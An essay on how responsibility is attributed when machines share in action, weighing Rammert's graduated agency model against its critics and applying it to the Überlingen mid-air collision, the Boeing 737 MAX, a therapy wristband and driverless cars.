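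The distinction is useful when a machine carries out someone else's plan. Suppose a warehouse manager tells a robot to clear an aisle before noon, and the robot drives over a worker's foot. The robot caused the injury, and the manager's order explains the rush. These explanations are compatible, but neither settles who was at fault, because the manager may have had good reason to rely on the robot's sensors.

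In *Deutung und Delegation* ("Interpretation and Delegation"), Schulz-Schaeffer (2008) keeps the 2002 model's premise that agency depends on attribution, and describes two ways in which it is attributed to technology. Observers may interpret what a machine does as an action, and people may delegate to it an action that they would otherwise perform themselves. He later analysed technology that has some autonomy but that people still use as an instrument. A machine can evidently have considerable freedom in how it does a job that somebody else has set.

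Delegation is a better starting point for responsibility than contribution, because a person hands over a task for reasons. Although the manager cannot explain each of the robot's movements, she can explain why she gave it the task, what she knew about its reliability and whether she kept people out of the aisle. Similar questions arise when one person gives work to another. But a human employee can share the blame for a badly done job, while a robot cannot take any of it from the manager unless someone has already shown that machines can be responsible.

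This argument applies only to those who delegated the task. Drivers do not knowingly delegate to a braking program they have never heard of, and a patient whose hospital uses software to sort referrals has delegated nothing. In these cases, the manufacturer or the hospital decided to hand the task over. The concept helps identify who decided, but judging how carefully they should have decided still requires a norm.

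### Whether to call machines agents at all

The most direct challenge to Rammert's vocabulary comes from Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?* (2020). They oppose the growing tendency in philosophy and sociology to describe AI systems as agents or even moral agents. Their three main targets are Luciano Floridi, who is willing to call some programs moral agents although they bear no responsibility; Deborah Johnson, who ties the moral significance of computers to human intentions; and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who studies how technologies shape their users' moral choices. Rammert is not one of the three, so applying their objection to him extends it.

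The objection rests on the usual meaning of "agent" in the philosophy of action, which is someone who acts for reasons and can give them. A computer does not meet this condition, although its behaviour has causes and may matter morally. Using one word for both the computer and its user hides this difference in descriptions of their interaction, which becomes a practical problem when something goes wrong. In an earlier German article, Fritz and Brandt (2019) wrote that those who call technology an agent accept that responsibility in complex relationships may remain unclear. The 2020 article therefore recommends keeping "agent" and "agency" for human beings, and using separate concepts for the different entities, causes and relationships involved. It argues that this does justice to both human responsibility and the moral importance of what computers do.

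Their worry is understandable, because an official who tells an applicant that "the system rejected your claim" names something the applicant cannot question and leaves out the people who set the criteria and the office that chose to use them.

Rammert could reply that his three levels already make the distinctions that Fritz and colleagues ask for. A researcher using them to describe the rejected claim would have to say that the program applied fixed rules, that the office could have overruled it, and that someone else wrote the criteria. This is more informative than saying either that "the system rejected your claim" or that only humans act.

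The reply rebuts the charge that the model treats all contributors alike. It is weaker at the third level, where software can also qualify. Fritz and colleagues could say that including software there is the confusion they warned against, and that adding a level does not remove it.

The model also omits a difference that matters for responsibility. It ranks an official who follows a formal procedure about as low on contingency as a simple program, which is reasonable as a description of how much either varies a decision. But the official could have stopped to reflect, even though he did not. An applicant can ask him why he followed a procedure that was plainly producing absurd results, and can fairly resent a bad answer. Judging him therefore requires considering the capacities he had as well as the level at which he acted.

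Users of a graduated model can therefore answer Fritz and colleagues only if they add a separate account of answerability, such as Loh's. The dispute is then largely about words. The wording still matters outside universities, because a newspaper reader who learns that an algorithm "acted" will not know which level of agency the author meant. Whether such language leads people to blame humans less is an empirical question.

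Reserving the word "agent" for humans ensures that the responsible party is always a person or an organisation, but it does not help to decide whether that is the programmer, the office or the official.

### Who is in charge of the collaboration

The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that automated cars have a limited kind of agency but still places the responsibility with people. He describes driving such a car as a collaboration between human and robot, with the human side in charge. People decide where the car should go, and they can supervise it, stop it or change its software. As long as they have such control, even indirectly, Nyholm sees no threat to human responsibility. His main question is which of the people is most responsible, and he thinks the answer depends on the details of each case. He comes to this question from the philosophical debate about robots and agency, independently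 of Rammert.

Nyholm's view fits well with Rammert's hierarchical integration, where someone fixes the tasks in advance, but less well with framed interactivity, where the program may control the user. If the program had in effect controlled the driver by warning her too late to act, her formal authority over the car would be a poor reason to blame her. Nyholm could then hold responsible the company that designed the warnings and can update them.

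Indirect control of this kind supports some responsibilities better than others. A company that can update its cars has a duty to correct a fault once it learns of it. But being able to correct the fault afterwards does not show that the company could have prevented an earlier crash. That depends on what the company knew or should have found out by then, which is the question Matthias asked about his learning lift. Even if several people had some control, each may have had too little to deserve much blame. The philosopher John Danaher describes a further difficulty, which he calls a retribution gap, where people want someone punished for a robot's harm but nobody is a fitting target.

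Anna Strasser, also a philosopher, is more open to giving machines a share of responsibility. She grants that humans and artificial systems differ crucially, but asks whether humans must therefore bear all the responsibility. She finds it plausible to distribute moral responsibility between the two in some interactions. One possible reason she considers is that artificial agents surpass people in certain abilities. She starts from the debate over whether machines can be moral agents, whereas Rammert starts from the sociology of action.

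A program's superior ability affects what we can expect of the people involved. If a diagnostic program detects tumours that no radiologist can see, it would be unfair to blame the radiologist for missing one that the program also missed. But excusing the radiologist does not by itself transfer her share of the blame to the program. The program would also have to be able to answer for the mistake, or Strasser would need to explain why a share of moral responsibility does not require this. Similarly, if a court assigned 30 percent of the fault to the program, the patient would still have to recover that share of the compensation from the hospital, the manufacturer or an insurer, or go without it.

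## Studies of cars, cockpits and other automated settings

Johannes Weyer, a sociologist of technology at the Technical University of Dortmund, used the idea of distributed action in empirical research on cockpits and cars. In *Creating order in hybrid systems*, Weyer and Reineke (2005) praise Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's classification of mixed systems of people and machines, but object that their model of distributed action has no standard for judging which systems are desirable. They add that the model treats people and machines as equivalent without describing how they interact, and that it still lacked empirical evidence.

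Such evidence can concern three different questions:

- Do people ascribe action to the machine?
- Do they feel that they have lost control to it?
- Whom do they hold responsible when something goes wrong?

How drivers describe the car's role, how much control they feel and whom they blame are separate questions, and the answer to one does not determine the others. A driver may say that "the car braked", yet feel fully in command and blame herself for following too closely. Another may regard his car as a mere tool, yet feel helpless in it and blame the manufacturer.

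### Experiments and surveys

Robin Fink, who worked with Weyer, studied attribution experimentally in *Attributionsprozesse in hybriden Systemen* (2009) ("Attribution Processes in Hybrid Systems"). Experiments suit Rammert's model because, in that model, agency depends partly on attribution. A researcher can vary how much a machine decides and record whether participants describe the machine differently. To learn about blame, the researcher would also have to stage a mishap and ask participants who should answer for it. Their answers would still be opinions, which could be mistaken or unfair.

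After several accidents had raised doubts about cockpit automation, Weyer surveyed airline pilots for *Can pilots still fly?* (2015) to find out whether they were confident working with increasingly autonomous systems. Their confidence was rather high, and it depended mostly on how far they saw humans and automation as symmetrical and on how they thought competences and roles had changed. They perceived only average complexity, and to Weyer's surprise this did not reduce their confidence. Pilots of regional jets differed markedly from the rest, presumably because they have many opportunities to collaborate with the automation.

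Confidence is related to a feeling of control, but a pilot can trust the autopilot and still feel that she has handed over too much. Pilots could also see the automation as a symmetrical partner without blaming it, and take for granted, as Rammert did, that an autopilot has no legal responsibility.

In *Vermenschlichung der Technik?* (2022) ("Humanising Technology?"), Weyer recounts that pilots had told him they still flew a Boeing themselves, whereas in an Airbus they felt that the computer was flying them. In the survey, Airbus and Boeing pilots differed much less than he had assumed. The remarks and the survey may both be right, since the survey measured confidence and the remarks were about who seemed to be flying.

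Weyer's *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit* ("Digital Transformation and Public Safety", 2017) presents a study of car drivers and the pilot study alongside a computer simulation of people interacting with autonomous technology. It treats this interaction as a matter of trust and acceptance and leaves blame aside. The simulation is even less relevant to blame, because its drivers follow rules the researchers wrote.

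### Feeling in control and having control

People can feel in control when they are not. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, passes the pilots' commands through a computer that keeps the aircraft within set limits. Weyer describes two crashes in which this automation played a part. In 1992, an A320 flying automatically crashed near Strasbourg without its pilots realising what was happening. At Warsaw in 1993, the system blocked the actions pilots would normally have used to control the situation.

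Matthias held that responsibility requires both knowledge and control. On Weyer's account, the Strasbourg crew lacked the knowledge and the Warsaw crew lacked the control. The Strasbourg crew would probably still have reported feeling in control on a questionnaire.

Weyer's other example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its large engines sat further forward than those of earlier models and generated extra lift, so Boeing added a program called MCAS that adjusted the aircraft's trim in the background. Faulty input signals led MCAS to destabilise the aircraft and counteract the pilots' corrections, and two planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing had not told pilots that the system was on board, how it worked or how to switch it off.

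MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, has a low level of agency in Rammert's model because it responded to a signal in a fixed way. Yet it overpowered pilots who could reflect and improvise. A machine's level of agency is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the outcome. It is also a poor guide to blame, which depends more on Boeing's failure to tell pilots about the system.

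### The mid-air collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo plane near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Both planes carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft through their transponders. TCAS first warns the pilots and then instructs them to climb or descend. The units on the two planes exchange signals so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The controller on the ground learns of these instructions only if a pilot reports them by radio.

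Weyer and Reineke reconstruct the last minute as follows:

- **23:34:42:** TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic.
- **23:34:49:** The controller in Zurich orders the Tupolev to descend. Its crew begins to do so without confirming.
- **23:34:56:** TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend, and they comply at once. The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev crew, who confirm it, although their own TCAS is instructing them to climb.
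- **23:35:19:** The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller.
- **23:35:32:** The aircraft collide.

How the controller should be judged depends partly on the order of events. Weyer writes in the main text that TCAS had already issued its instructions when the controller spoke, but Reineke's timeline, in the appendix, puts the controller's first order seven seconds before TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend. If the timeline is right, he was not overruling TCAS when he gave that order. Either way, he could not see TCAS's instructions.

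The Tupolev crew had to choose between following TCAS and following the controller. American procedures required pilots to obey TCAS, while Russian practice gave priority to the controller. The pilot flying the aircraft wanted to follow TCAS, but the pilot in command, an instructor unfamiliar with TCAS, insisted on the controller's order.

The controller was working alone at two desks and on two radio frequencies, because an informal practice allowed his colleague to rest during quiet nights. He was also guiding a third aircraft to Friedrichshafen. Maintenance work had disabled the visual display of the ground-based collision alert, and he missed its audible warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him, because the same work had cut off the telephone.

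Weyer and Reineke do not sort these contributors by Rammert's three levels of causality, contingency and intentionality. Doing so gives roughly this result:

| Contributor | Part in the collision | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Noticed the conflict late and ordered the Tupolev to descend | Intentionality |
| Tupolev crew | Disagreed, then followed the controller | Intentionality |
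| Boeing crew | Followed TCAS immediately | Capable of intentionality, but acting by trained procedure |
| TCAS units | Coordinated a climb and a descent | Contingency, with few options |
| Ground-based alert | Sounded a warning but displayed nothing | Causality |
| Telephone line | Blocked the call from Karlsruhe | Causality, through its failure |
| Resting colleague | Was not at the second desk | Capable of intentionality, but took no part |
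| Skyguide, the air traffic control company | Tolerated single staffing at night | Intentionality, as an organisation |
| Authors of the international rules | Left it unclear whether TCAS or the controller had priority | Intentionality |

TCAS's place among Rammert's levels of agency is open to dispute, but contingency fits better than the third level, intentionality. Weyer and Reineke quote an aviation journalist who wrote that the units "communicate intentions", and such wording can be grounds for placing a system on the third level. However, the units exchange signals about climbing and descending, which can be fully described in mechanical terms.

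The levels help explain the conflict, because a device that could choose between manoeuvres coordinated its choice with a similar device but not with the controller. The levels are less useful for the telephone, the blank display and the empty desk, which contributed through something that did not happen. Many people were absent from the Zurich control room that night, and the resting colleague's absence counts as a contribution only because someone should have been at the second desk, a norm that the model does not supply.

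Weyer observes that the pilots no longer had to work out whether to climb or descend, since TCAS had done so, but they had to decide within seconds whether to trust it. He calls this return of the human decision-maker an automation paradox, and notes that the pilot takes full responsibility for the decision. This is a plausible description of a pilot's duties, but it doesn't settle whether it is fair to blame a crew for choosing wrongly under contradictory rules.

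Germany's accident investigation bureau named much the same contributors in its 2004 report. The immediate causes it identified were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. The systemic causes included contradictory rules on TCAS and Skyguide's toleration of having only one controller working. The case study relies heavily on this report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Accident investigators also look for causes to prevent further accidents, and leave liability to the courts.

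Courts in three countries held different parties responsible. In 2006, a court in Konstanz held the German state liable to the Russian airline because Germany had handed control of this airspace to the Swiss company Skyguide without a valid legal basis. Germany appealed and later settled. In 2007, a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Spanish courts ordered the American companies behind the TCAS equipment to compensate victims' families, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld their liability in 2015. The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost his family in the crash killed him in 2004.

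These decisions support the remark by Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer that courts draw finer distinctions than the one between "human error" and "technical failure". They also show how much the law considers beyond a list of contributions. The German state does not appear in the table, and the lack of a legal basis did not affect the flight paths. The companies had to pay even though TCAS had some agency of its own.

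### A wristband in child psychiatry

In healthcare, Kropp and Renner offer a conceptual analysis. Their example of Noah, a boy with a washing compulsion, is a composite based on two research projects on sensor-assisted video therapy. His story ends with the offer of a wristband, so the device's later effects on him and his family are hypothetical. For example, it might prompt him to do a calming exercise in the middle of a sports lesson. The projects examined whether such sensors are useful and effective, and Kropp and Renner report no data on whom patients or therapists blame when one fails.

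They use Rammert mainly to support the view that agency depends on how a network is configured and coordinated. They draw on his 2002 text with Schulz-Schaeffer to contrast passive tools with more active technology. A blood pressure monitor is passive, a pacemaker intervenes by itself, and a wristband that adjusts its own warnings is more active still. They do not apply the three levels to Noah, his therapists and the device. Much of their argument comes from other theorists, including Latour and the organisation researcher Paul Leonardi.

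Their most useful point about responsibility is that the decisive moment is when an organisation decides to introduce AI, and that AI is never one of the actors who authorise that decision. If they are right, an inquiry into a harmful false alarm can begin with the people who approved the device.

Kropp and Renner end with seven guidelines, including keeping the design open to revision and continuously validating the data processing. They say therapists should be able to judge a patient's progress with and without sensor data, much as pilots practise landing without the autopilot. Like Weyer, they observe that automation relies on human judgement in exceptional cases, since the wristband cannot detect its own malfunctions. They give good reasons for their advice, but without observed cases they cannot show that the guidelines work.

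### Cars without drivers

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote in 2002 that developers were testing driverless cars only as an experiment. They expected future automated driving to depend on fitting the technology to the driver. They saw the task as finding the best way to divide actions among driver, vehicle, electronics, programs and navigation services.

This describes most cars fairly well, since brake and lane assistants work alongside a driver. But companies such as Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China now sell rides to the public in driverless cars. In 2022, Weyer still wrote about autonomous cars as something that might appear on the roads one day.

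The distributed model does not depend on the failed prediction, because people remain in the constellation even without a driver. A passenger chooses the destination, and remote staff can advise a car that cannot interpret a situation. The company decides on which streets and in what weather its cars run. Engineers change the software, mechanics clean the sensors, and pedestrians and other drivers respond to what the car does. A human driver did several of these jobs and was also there to help after an accident, so an investigator now has to find out who took over each job. Janina and Wulf Loh's conclusion that the driver must bear the responsibility in dilemmas does not help with driverless cars, since it applied only to cars with a driver.

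Weyer notes that a highly automated car in difficulty, unlike an aircraft, can pull over and switch on its hazard lights. An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 showed that pulling over can also be dangerous. A human driver struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, and fled. The driverless car hit her and stopped, but then dragged her about six metres while pulling over.

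The car showed what Rammert calls contingency, because its software selected one manoeuvre when others were possible. Researchers can use a case study to trace that selection to the software's misreading of the collision and to the engineers' decision that a car should pull over after a crash. They could also survey the city's residents to learn whether they blamed the car, the company or the driver who fled, but neither method would establish what Cruise owed the injured woman.

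California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators, and it had to answer for its own reporting as well as for the car's accident.
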